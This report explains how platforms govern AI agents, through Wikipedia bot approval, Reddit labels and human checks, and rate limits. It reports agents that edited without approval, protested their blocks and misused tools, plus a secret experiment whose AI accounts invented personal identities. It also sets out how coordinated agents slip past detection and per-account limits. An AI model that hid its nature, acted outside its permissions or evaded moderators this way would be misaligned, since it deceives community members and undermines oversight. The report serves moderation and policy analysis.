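# Moderation and disclosure rules for online communities of people and AI agents

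## How people and AI agents share online communities, and what rules can govern them

An online community is a website or app, such as a forum, social network, review site or Wikipedia, whose members post, reply to one another and vote on what others will see. Operators long assumed that a person ran nearly every account, apart from some simple software that posted the weather or removed spam. AI agents have made that assumption unsafe. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that takes actions, such as posting or editing, without a person approving each one. Agents now hold accounts in communities built for people, and on a few sites nearly all the members are agents. One is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 as a copy of the discussion site Reddit for agents. Platforms, volunteer moderators and legislatures have responded with quite different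 kinds of rules, and a rule that works against one problem can be useless against another.

### What an agent with an account can do

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, points it to a public file of instructions. The agent follows these to register an account, and the operator usually proves ownership with a post on another social network. The agent then runs on a schedule, checking the feed, writing posts, commenting on other posts, voting them up or down and following other accounts.

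Operators control an agent mainly through a text that sets out its identity, interests, tone and norms. Because the operator writes this text rather than the posts, even an honest operator may not know what the agent will post. Agents vary a lot in how much they act on their own. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found only a minority of active Moltbook agents were autonomous, with people shaping the rest more closely.

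An automated account, or bot, is any account run by software, so the term covers both AI agents and much older, simpler programs. The older programs followed fixed rules, such as sending a set reply whenever a post contained a certain word. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts them with bots that use language models and can adapt their text to the conversation and to the person they are addressing.

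AI agents can make coordinated accounts harder for moderators to detect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that detection mostly depends on finding behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. This catches two hundred accounts that post the same sentence in the same minute, but it can miss two hundred agents that push the same line on an election while using different slang, keeping different hours and disagreeing about football. The paper defines a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate toward a shared goal and adapt to the reactions they get, with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) points out that a large volume of AI-written propaganda is not enough to meet this definition. Most of the available statistics measure that volume rather than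 swarms.

### Three meanings of "agents outnumber people"

The claim that agents outnumber people in a community can mean that agents hold more accounts, write more posts, or have more influence on what members see. The agents' share can differ widely across these three measures.

A hypothetical gardening forum has 60 people and 40 agents as active members. In one week each person writes 2 posts and each agent writes 12, so people write 120 posts and agents write 480. Members open posts 5,000 times that week, and 4,000 of those times the post is by a person, because most members come to read neighbours they already know.

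| Measure | People | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Posts in the week | 120 | 480 | 80% |
| Times members opened a post | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

An agent-majority community is one in which agents hold most accounts or produce most posts, so this forum qualifies on posts alone. Suppose the forum begins to order its front page by votes. People seldom vote, and a typical post gets six votes from them, while the 40 agents vote on everything. If the agents have similar tastes, as they may well when many run on the same language model, their 40 votes outweigh the six from people and determine which posts appear at the top. Agents would then be choosing what everybody reads, even though they do only a small share of the reading and people might have written all the top posts.

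Real data show similar gaps. Goyal and colleagues compared five topic communities on Moltbook with the Reddit communities of the same name over two weeks. There were only 5,042 agents to 81,083 Reddit authors, but the average agent contributed 14.8 posts and comments, compared with 2.3 for the average Reddit author, so the agents wrote about 40% as much in total. If the two populations shared one site and kept their habits, agents would hold about 6% of the accounts and write 28% of the posts and comments.

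Music streaming is the clearest case of AI content that is plentiful but has little influence. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) put AI-made tracks at about 44% of daily uploads to the French service Deezer but under 3% of streams. Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent, probably the work of bots. By July the share of uploads had reached half, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Some of the gap between uploads and streams probably comes from Deezer's rules rather than listeners' taste, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put the number of tracks excluded so far at more than 42 million.

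The figures for social media are weaker. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports results from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. Among posts its users scanned between July and October 2026, the software flagged 42% as AI on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit. These numbers rely on the vendor's own detector and cover only the feeds of people who chose to install it. The detector also flags AI text whether an agent posted it or a person pasted it from a chatbot. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate that bots produce roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events, but that estimate counts simple scripts as bots too.

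Counting accounts is not much easier. If one operator runs a thousand accounts on one model, it is unclear whether that is one agent or a thousand. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats this as a practical problem for the law, which has to connect what an AI system does to the humans best able to control it. Moderators have much the same need, because knowing that 40 agents are on the gardening forum is less useful than knowing whether one operator sent them or 40 did.

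### Manipulation and cascades

Manipulation here means changing what people believe or do by hiding who is acting, how many are acting, or why. Suppose a battery company runs 30 agents on a cycling forum, each with its own name and history, and each mentions at some point that it is happy with the company's battery. Readers would mistake one seller for 30 satisfied customers. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this works because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence. A crowd's combined judgment is useful only if its members judge independently, and here they do not. If the company instead praised the battery all day from a single account under its own name, that would be advertising rather than manipulation.

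A cascade is a chain in which each participant copies or reacts to earlier ones, so something small can grow large. Suppose an agent misreads a news story and posts that the town's tap water is unsafe. An hour later, another agent sees the post, replies with concern and upvotes it. The upvote makes the post more visible, so more agents see it, and some of them repeat a summary in other threads. By evening, townspeople find six threads on the subject and buy bottled water. No one lied or coordinated, and the same thing would have happened if every account in the chain had been honestly labeled as an AI.

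The two can also combine when an operator plants the first post in the hope that others will spread it. Schroeder and colleagues expect the influence of such agents to reach well past the accounts they deal with directly, though they present this as a conditional forecast. The main historical case they discuss gives reason to be wary of alarmist predictions. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible, but cheaper and faster posting does not by itself put posts in front of people who can be swayed.

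### The kinds of rule

Seven kinds of rule recur across platforms and laws.

| Rule | What it acts on | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Who may enter: the operator applies before the agent may act | Reviewers, often volunteers, who judge each application and block agents that skip it |
| Outright ban | Who may enter, or what anyone may post | Moderators and platform staff, who first have to spot the agent or the AI text |
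| Human verification | Who may enter or stay: the account must show that a person is behind it, though not necessarily which person | The platform, or an outside company that runs the check |
| Identity disclosure | What readers know about an account or system: that it is an AI | The operator, who declares it, and a platform or regulator that penalises silence |
| Content label | What readers know about one text, image or video: that AI made it | The person posting, or the platform's detection software |
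| Rate limit | How much an account may do in a given time | The platform's servers, automatically |
| Demotion | How far a post or account travels, without removing it | The platform's ranking system |

Most existing policy concerns content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published rules of 40 popular platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Some of those rules will have changed since. Twenty-seven platforms explicitly said how they govern AI-made content, and 18 had rules on disclosing or labelling it. Only five restricted it beyond their ordinary rules. Of those five, the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp banned AI-written contributions. The publishing site Medium allowed them but kept fully AI-written articles out of its recommendations.

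Agents also vote and follow accounts, however, and an upvote cannot carry a label. On the gardening forum, labelling all 480 agent posts would not stop agents' votes from affecting the order of the front page. Account-level identity disclosure would help more, because the forum could then discount votes from declared agents, but readers would still not know what an agent is trying to do. Intent disclosure is a separate and more demanding requirement to tell people what an AI has been instructed to achieve, such as changing their view.

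Labels and bans also depend on recognising AI work. Nine of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied look for digital signatures that image, audio and video generators attach to their output, and five describe classifiers, programs trained to tell AI content from human content. Detection is least reliable for plain text, which is mostly what agents produce. Gao and colleagues interpret Medium's and Yelp's reliance on demotion as a practical response to this problem. A post demoted by mistake can still reach some readers, unlike one that is removed. But a person whose post is demoted may never find out why. Authors can at least see labels, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal when software had marked human work as AI.

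Rules that depend on the operator's honesty have a different weakness, because the battery company will not declare its 30 customers. Someone has to look for undeclared accounts, and platforms have mixed reasons to do it. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. They therefore favour legal mandates with outside audits, backed by penalties such as removal from app stores, but they also warn that governments could use badly drafted mandates to punish platforms selectively. I don't think either risk cancels the other, and the balance between them depends on who writes the mandate and who audits it.

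### How a rate limit works

Rate limits are the easiest of these rules to enforce because they don't require judging who or what is behind an account. A common way to build one is the token bucket, in which each account has a notional bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens. Each action uses one token, and the server adds new ones at a steady rate. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses or delays the action. When it is full, the server discards new tokens, so an account that stays quiet for a month cannot then make a month's worth of posts at once.

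If an account's bucket holds 5 tokens and gains one every 20 seconds, the account can act 5 times in a row after being idle. It can then act once every 20 seconds, or 3 times a minute, 180 times an hour and 4,320 times a day. Over any *t* seconds it can take at most 5 + *t*/20 actions, so the burst matters a good deal in the first minute but hardly at all over a day.

This bucket would allow 4,320 posts a day, far more than any person writes. In the comparison by Goyal and colleagues, the busiest Reddit author wrote 216 posts and comments in two weeks, and the busiest Moltbook agent wrote 4,219, which is still less than the bucket's limit for a single day. Refilling the bucket more slowly is a poor fix. To hold an account to about 100 actions a day, the bucket would have to gain only one token about every 14 minutes, and a person in a lively conversation would run out after five replies.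 Platforms therefore add a daily cap and use the bucket to control the pace. With a cap of 100, an agent posting as fast as the bucket allows would reach the cap in under 32 minutes, while most people would never notice it.

The social network Bluesky allows each account 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day, according to its *Rate Limits*. Creating a record uses 3 points, updating one uses 2 and deleting one uses 1. A like counts as a record, so the limits cover the kind of action that labels miss. An account can create up to 1,666 records in an hour, and at that rate it uses up its daily points in seven hours. Bluesky wanted to constrain spam bots without affecting any human user, so it set the limits very high. They stop a bot that likes every post on the network, but an agent that writes 500 persuasive replies a day stays far below them.

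All of these limits apply to each account separately. If the 40 agents on the gardening forum all have full buckets of 5, they can take 200 actions within seconds, enough to start a cascade. An operator with 50 accounts gets 50 buckets and 50 daily caps. Using many accounts that look independent to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Bluesky also limits account creation to 100 accounts every five minutes from one internet address, but without other checks that would still allow 28,800 new accounts a day.

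## Wikipedia: approval before a bot may edit

English Wikipedia allows software to edit its pages only after volunteers have approved the specific job it will do. Volunteers also write and enforce the site's rules, while the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. The reason given in Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in May 2024, is that bots can edit far faster than people, get less scrutiny per edit and can cause severe disruption if they go wrong. Under the policy, a bot is any program that makes changes without further human decisions after launch. This definition covers AI agents, although editors designed the approval process for much simpler programs.

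### How a bot gets approval

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and identifies their own account on the bot's user page. The operator remains responsible for every edit and has to repair any damage.
2. The operator files a public request stating precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. The request should link to discussions in which other editors supported the task.
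3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and fixes mistakes, and anyone may comment.
4. If the trial goes well and the task has support, the group approves it. Another trusted volunteer then gives the account a "bot" flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
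5. The bot can now run, by convention at no more than 20 edits a minute unless the operator has explicit approval to go faster. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

Any administrator may block an unapproved bot at once, without first showing that its edits were bad. To test a bot before applying for approval, an operator may make a very small number of edits on practice pages called sandboxes. The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence, saying that someone who drives well without a licence can still get into trouble, and that having one does not entitle anybody to speed.

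The approval process suits narrow, predictable jobs such as renaming categories. Under the policy, unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context. These include spelling and grammar corrections, because nobody can foresee every case in which a correction would be wrong. An operator can get an exception by showing that no such errors will occur, for instance by giving the bot a complete list of changes in advance. An AI agent that picks its own topics and writes its own sentences could hardly meet that standard.

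Naming the operator also helps against manipulation. Wikipedia treats a bot account as an additional account of the person who runs it, so other editors can see when one person runs several approved bots.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist began writing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including new ones on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, operated the agent, which was built on Anthropic's model Claude. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. He did not review the edits before they went live, according to *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the agent's blog.

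The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. One left a standard warning on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. In another blog post, *Being Flagged* (2026), it wrote that the notice should have been there from the start. It also said that it had checked its citations against outside databases, and that the editor who left the warning had recognised a pattern without checking the citations.

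An editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

The agent disclosed that it was an AI, but this did not satisfy the bot policy, which required a public request, a trial and a named operator before the first article. The agent had not filed a request, and it called the block "Fair" on its blog. A request would probably have failed anyway, because under a guideline adopted the previous November, language models should not write new Wikipedia articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both rules applied however good an article's citations were.

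Some days later, Lebleu asked on the talk page what the agent was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent replied that the operator had set a general direction and that it had chosen the articles itself. It also named the operator. An editor tried the string of characters again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and asked any uninvolved editor to file it formally. An administrator removed its access to the talk page as well, and the agent continued its protests on its blog and on Moltbook.

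It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Gizmodo reported that Jacobs later called the ban an overreaction and acknowledged that he might have suggested the protest posts. The Wikipedian adds that an editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts to stop the agent. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents will protest against moderators unprompted.

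This case is better evidence for requiring a person to be responsible for a bot. Under the bot policy, operators should not answer messages from the bot's account and are expected to deal with questions themselves. In this case, editors spent days questioning a program about instructions that its operator could have explained.

### The ban on AI-written articles

On 20 March 2026, editors replaced the November rule with a much broader guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. They approved it by 40 votes to 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The debate was already under way when TomWikiAssist appeared. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of growing complaints about AI text that were overwhelming editors.

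The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. By 27 March the first exception had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

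The ban covers a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer as well as an agent that posts its own text. It also applies to approved bots, since a bot flag does not exempt an account from the rules on content. An agent could still apply for approval to do other work. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales suggested that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but he would not let them edit articles directly.

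The guideline warns editors against imposing sanctions based on style alone, because some people write much as language models do. Editors should also consider whether the text complies with the main content policies and look at the person's recent edits. Mistakes can harm the person accused. In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being falsely accused of adding AI text and a "bruising" search for a remedy. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but it describes the kind of error the warning is meant to prevent.

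The warning also makes undeclared agents harder to deal with. Volunteers noticed TomWikiAssist by its style, and it then confirmed that it was an agent. If it had claimed to be a person, they would have needed other evidence.

### Removing an editor's work without checking every edit

Another guideline, in force by early June 2026, deals with what such an account leaves behind. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a whole series of contributions without reviewing each one. They can do this if the contributor falls into one of four groups:

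- Administrators have blocked the contributor for AI use.
- The contributor is inactive, with no more than five article edits in the last 30 days.
- The contributor admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up.
- Editors have agreed at a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.

The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. A blocked contributor first gets time to appeal, usually about a week. An editor can then nominate an article for deletion if the contributor is its only significant author. If nobody removes the nomination within five days, an administrator not involved in the dispute checks that the conditions are met and deletes the article.

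Someone who wants to remove a passage ordinarily has to find something wrong with it, but this approach allows removal based on the editor's record and when the passage was added. Anyone may restore the passage, but they must first check all the content and its sources, fix what is wrong and take responsibility for the result.

Suppose an account has added 200 passages, and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 100 hours. If editors instead check 20, agree that the account has been posting AI text, and undo the other 180 at a minute each, the job takes 13 hours. But if 50 of those 180 passages were accurate, this also removes accurate text, and restoring each passage takes someone half an hour. Many will probably never be restored, because the person with the most reason to restore them may be blocked.

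The guideline does little to reward honesty about AI use. An editor who admits to using AI and agrees to a clean-up makes it easier for others to remove their past work, including the sound parts, while one who denies it and stays active can force others to seek agreement at a noticeboard first.

### Agents whose operator never applied

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported finding activity by agents it believes OpenAI was running. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Nobody had sought approval before the agents edited Wikimedia's wikis. Most of the edits were in sandboxes, and none were on pages that general readers would see. Some agents also tried to misuse Wikimedia's tools to reach other websites, but the foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data, or used them to coordinate.

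The sandbox edits, though unapproved, may not have been a breach. English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval, and other language editions have their own rules. Whether the exemption applied would depend on how many edits the agents made and where. It would not cover the agents' changes to a tool's settings.

Traffic was probably the bigger problem. The agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of queries on Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The foundation believes this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on Wikimedia's incident report, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

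Approval does little about traffic from agents that only read pages, because the process covers actions that the site logs, such as edits, uploads and new accounts. The policy forbids bots to download large parts of Wikipedia page by page and directs their operators to bulk copies instead. But an agent that only reads needs no account, so administrators have no account to block.

The foundation found the activity only after reports about OpenAI agents on other sites prompted it to look, and it published its findings almost five months after the outage. It believes the activity came from OpenAI but has not established this. OpenAI did not respond to questions from Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies at least to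 make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how agents use their services. Approval depends on such identification, because volunteers cannot hold an operator to the conditions of a request if they do not know which edits are the operator's.

### Seconds to write, hours to check

The main argument for approval in advance is that an agent can post much faster than a volunteer can check. Suppose an agent writes an article with 20 citations in one minute. If a volunteer needs three minutes to open each source and compare it with the text, checking the article takes an hour. An agent that keeps writing at that rate for an hour creates 60 hours of work. Even if half the articles are good, volunteers have to check them all to find out which ones.

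Deletion used to make the imbalance worse. An ordinary deletion requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025, editors adopted a faster process for AI-generated articles that nobody had reviewed. An article can qualify if it contains a leftover phrase in which the chatbot addresses its user, which suggests that the person who posted the text never read it. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an editor argues that if people can generate bogus text quickly, editors need to be able to delete it as quickly. However, an agent that cleans up its own drafts would remove such phrases, and its articles would still need a proper check.

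Approving a simple bot after a trial saves volunteers a lot of checking. Suppose they spend five minutes on each of 50 trial edits, a little over four hours in all, and the bot then makes 10,000 more edits of the same kind. Checking those at the same pace would take about 833 hours. The trial can replace that work because the program follows the same rules on its last edit as on its first.

Fifty good trial edits are much weaker evidence about the next 10,000 when the bot is an AI agent. The agent may write well about a betting site and then misread a medical study, and its operator can change its instructions or underlying model without anyone on Wikipedia noticing. Volunteers could approve agents only for narrow tasks or repeat the trial whenever the model changes, but repeated trials would take up some of the time that approval saves them.

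Figures for the real burden on reviewers are scarce. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of Wiki Education's training programmes, counts 1,406 alerts for AI text in the second half of 2025. Only 314 concerned live articles, and most of the others came from practice work. The editors were people on supervised courses, so the count shows how much work one group can create for reviewers but does not measure the work created by autonomous agents. The count also depends on the detector's accuracy.

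The usual objection to requiring approval is that it deters honest operators while dishonest ones ignore it. According to ForkLog, Lebleu told reporters that other agents have a reason to hide because disclosure leads to a ban. The second agent that editors caught that month had not disclosed what it was. The Wikipedian reports that on 19 March editors raised the alarm about HermeneuticMind, an account that was posting AI-written edits through home internet connections and ignoring warnings. An administrator blocked the account, as had happened to the first agent, which had admitted what it was.

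Two cases are too few to show how operators generally respond, and TomWikiAssist is an imperfect example of an honest bot deterred by the approval process. Volunteers had flagged its writing before it disclosed anything, and its operator never applied, so the outcome of an application is unknown. Nobody has counted the useful agents whose operators looked at the process and gave up. The other half of the objection is stronger, because an agent can edit at a human pace, far below 20 edits a minute, and the approval process would not detect it.

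The approval rule still helps once volunteers have found an agent. An administrator can block it for lacking approval without having to prove that its articles are wrong, which saves the hours of checking that make agents such a burden. Labelling bots without approving them first, as Reddit does, is less work for honest operators, but it leaves out the trial and the chance for other members to refuse the task.

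## Reddit: labels for bots and human checks on suspicious accounts

Reddit lets software post without a public trial if its account carries a label, and it can ask a suspicious account to show that a person is behind it. The company announced this system in March 2026. A secret experiment that researchers ran on the site a year earlier is a good test case for it, because the accounts hid what they were and much about them is now public.

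### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI content and bots, and the team told neither the members nor the moderators what it was doing.

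The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which won 137 deltas. Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. The personas described in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a man describing his own statutory rape, a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released. They found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience and 46% referred to the identity of the person they were answering. They used a language model to code the comments, then checked a sample of 100 identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors.

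The team's withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the comments were produced. Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the treatment. Language models then wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours. Because a person reviewed each comment, these accounts were not AI agents in the strict sense.

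| Version | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | Training on past comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary members' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

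For the personalised version, another model guessed the author's details from up to 100 of their past posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces that model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). They also filed an ethics complaint and asked the university not to publish the results, arguing that publication would encourage more experiments on people who had not agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral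 and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers replied that the experiment could show how people behave around real manipulators only if participants were unaware of it. They still decided not to publish, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

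### How much the experiment can support

The lack of consent does not make the figures false, but they are hard to check because no paper has been published and no journal has reviewed the analysis. The released comments are not enough to check them, because they are not labeled by the version that produced them.

The comparison with human members is the weakest part. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded those that were later deleted. It did not say whether it also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. Over the whole experiment, the team's 1,783 comments received 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8%. That is lower than any of the three rates in the draft but still well above 3%.

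The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that the AI accounts could make up whatever personal story suited the argument, while honest members were limited to their own experiences. The result may therefore show that made-up stories persuade people, whether a person or an AI writes them. A delta is also only a user's public statement that a reply changed their view, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted.

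The comparison between the three versions is sounder, because the team assigned posts to them at random. Personalised replies did about as well as generic ones, which gives little support to the fear that profiling made the comments persuasive. But the intervals are so wide that the team could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

The experiment gives much better evidence about concealment than about persuasion. Some of the accounts argued with people for four months, and the researchers report that no member ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments. That finding doesn't depend on the persuasion rates being right.

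### Labels and registration

In Reddit's *Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)* (2026), posted on 25 March, chief executive Steve Huffman told users to assume that anyone they talk to is human "unless otherwise labeled". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that a developer has registered or Reddit has identified. From 31 March, the labels appeared on apps' account profiles instead of on the content they post, so readers who see only a comment may miss the label.

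Developers register their software to get a label. Reddit also notified accounts it had already identified as automated. Developers who registered by the end of June could receive a bounty for moving their software to Reddit's own platform.

The duties that come with registration are in Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*. An app, which under this policy can be a simple bot or an AI agent, must do the following:

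- It must have a developer profile, and it must not evade Reddit's labels.
- It must have a clear purpose and use only the forums and functions it needs.
- It must get a user's explicit consent before engaging in private communication.
- Its account must do nothing but the app's work, so an operator who also wants to chat needs a second account.
- It must not manipulate votes or karma, Reddit's reputation score.
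- It must not spam, which includes posting the same or very similar content across forums.

Reddit can respond to a breach by withdrawing access to its data or suspending the app and any associated accounts. The policy also forbids inferring sensitive traits, such as political affiliation, from Reddit data, so the Zurich team's profiling would be a breach today.

Software also needs Reddit's approval to use the site's API, the official channel for programs to exchange data with the site. The company makes this decision itself, unlike on Wikipedia. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser, as a person would, does not use the API.

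A later clarification of Reddit's Rule 8, "Don't break the site", requires AI agents to identify themselves and register. It also prohibits using scripts or AI to create accounts, and gives the example of an operator who creates dozens or hundreds. The label is therefore compulsory under the rule, but in practice it depends on the operator declaring the account or Reddit finding it.

### When Reddit asks for a human

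Reddit may check an undeclared account if something about it suggests automation. Huffman said checks would be rare and would not apply to most users. One signal is how fast an account posts. Reddit has not published the full list, and doing so would help operators avoid the signals.

Reddit's internal notes on removed spam, which it accidentally showed to some moderators in 2021, give a better idea of what the company can see. According to *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), the notes recorded the account's age, karma, internet provider and browser details, the number of reports against it, and a spam score for the text. The current system may use different signals. Huffman also wants to count informal complaints, such as a reply that calls the account a bot.

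The announcement lists three ways to pass.

| Method | What the person does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Unlocks a login key stored on a phone or computer, for example with a fingerprint | Someone was probably present |
| Third-party biometric service, such as World ID | Proves to an outside company that they are a distinct human being | One particular person is behind the account, though not who it is |
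| Government ID, through an outside company | Submits an identity document | A person with a valid document is behind the account |

At launch, Reddit used only checks on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Face ID, and was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Huffman called government ID the least private and least preferred option, to be used where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail the checks, but the announcement does not specify the restrictions or how long they would last.

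These measures don't apply to people who post AI-written text. Huffman agreed that such text "can feel off" but chose not to restrict it across the site. He let individual forums set their own rules instead.

### Which of the Zurich accounts would this have caught?

A label that depends on operators declaring their accounts would not have caught any of them. The team believed its experiment would work only if people didn't know about it, so it had a strong reason not to register. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report, the researchers denied breaking the forum's rule against bots on the grounds that a person reviewed the comments. They could have made the same argument about the [App] label.

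If Reddit had somehow labelled the accounts anyway, nobody would have believed that an account marked as software had worked at a shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, because AI accounts can build up credibility they have not earned. That is a strong objection to relying on operators to disclose, but a visible label would have made these particular lies less believable.

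Checks triggered by behaviour would have done better, at least at first. The team launched 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit's automated filters had caught 21 of them (62%). Reddit shadow-banned those accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without removing the accounts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that nobody caught them. The signals that exposed the 21 accounts are not public, but similar ones might well trigger a check today.

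The other 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be their combined total, because ten a day from each would have produced more than 15,000 comments in four months. Each account therefore posted about once a day, after an irregular delay and with different text every time, so a filter for rapid or repetitive posting would have found very little to flag.

The bigger weakness comes after an account is flagged. A researcher could have passed the check by unlocking a passkey on a phone. Novaknown is right on this point, because a real person was behind every account. If Reddit had offered the 21 accounts a check instead of hiding them, some might have returned to the forum. The announcement does say that Reddit will keep removing spam, so passing a check would not necessarily protect an account that breaks other rules.

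A passkey also doesn't show that different people are behind different accounts. If each check takes 30 seconds, one researcher could complete the checks for all 13 accounts in under seven minutes. An operator with 1,000 accounts would need more than eight hours, which is a nuisance but hardly prohibitive if the accounts are valuable. A credential issued once per person could stop this if Reddit accepted each credential for only one account.

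### 100,000 removals a day

Huffman said in his announcement that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. This figure describes a long-standing operation rather than a result of the new policy, according to an editor's note in PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

The figure does not show how many of the accounts used AI, how many belonged to real people or how many similar accounts Reddit missed. If removals doubled next year, the cause could be better detection or more bots. The total may also count the same operators repeatedly. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale in November 2026 for about 9 cents each, and at that price replacing a day's removals would cost roughly $9,300.

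Reddit's transparency report for July to December 2025 is more detailed but has the same limits. Spam accounted for 54% of the removals made by Reddit's own staff and systems, and automated systems raised 86% of the flags that led to a review of a post or comment. Neither figure measures how often Reddit was right, and both predate the human checks.

### Enforcement since the launch

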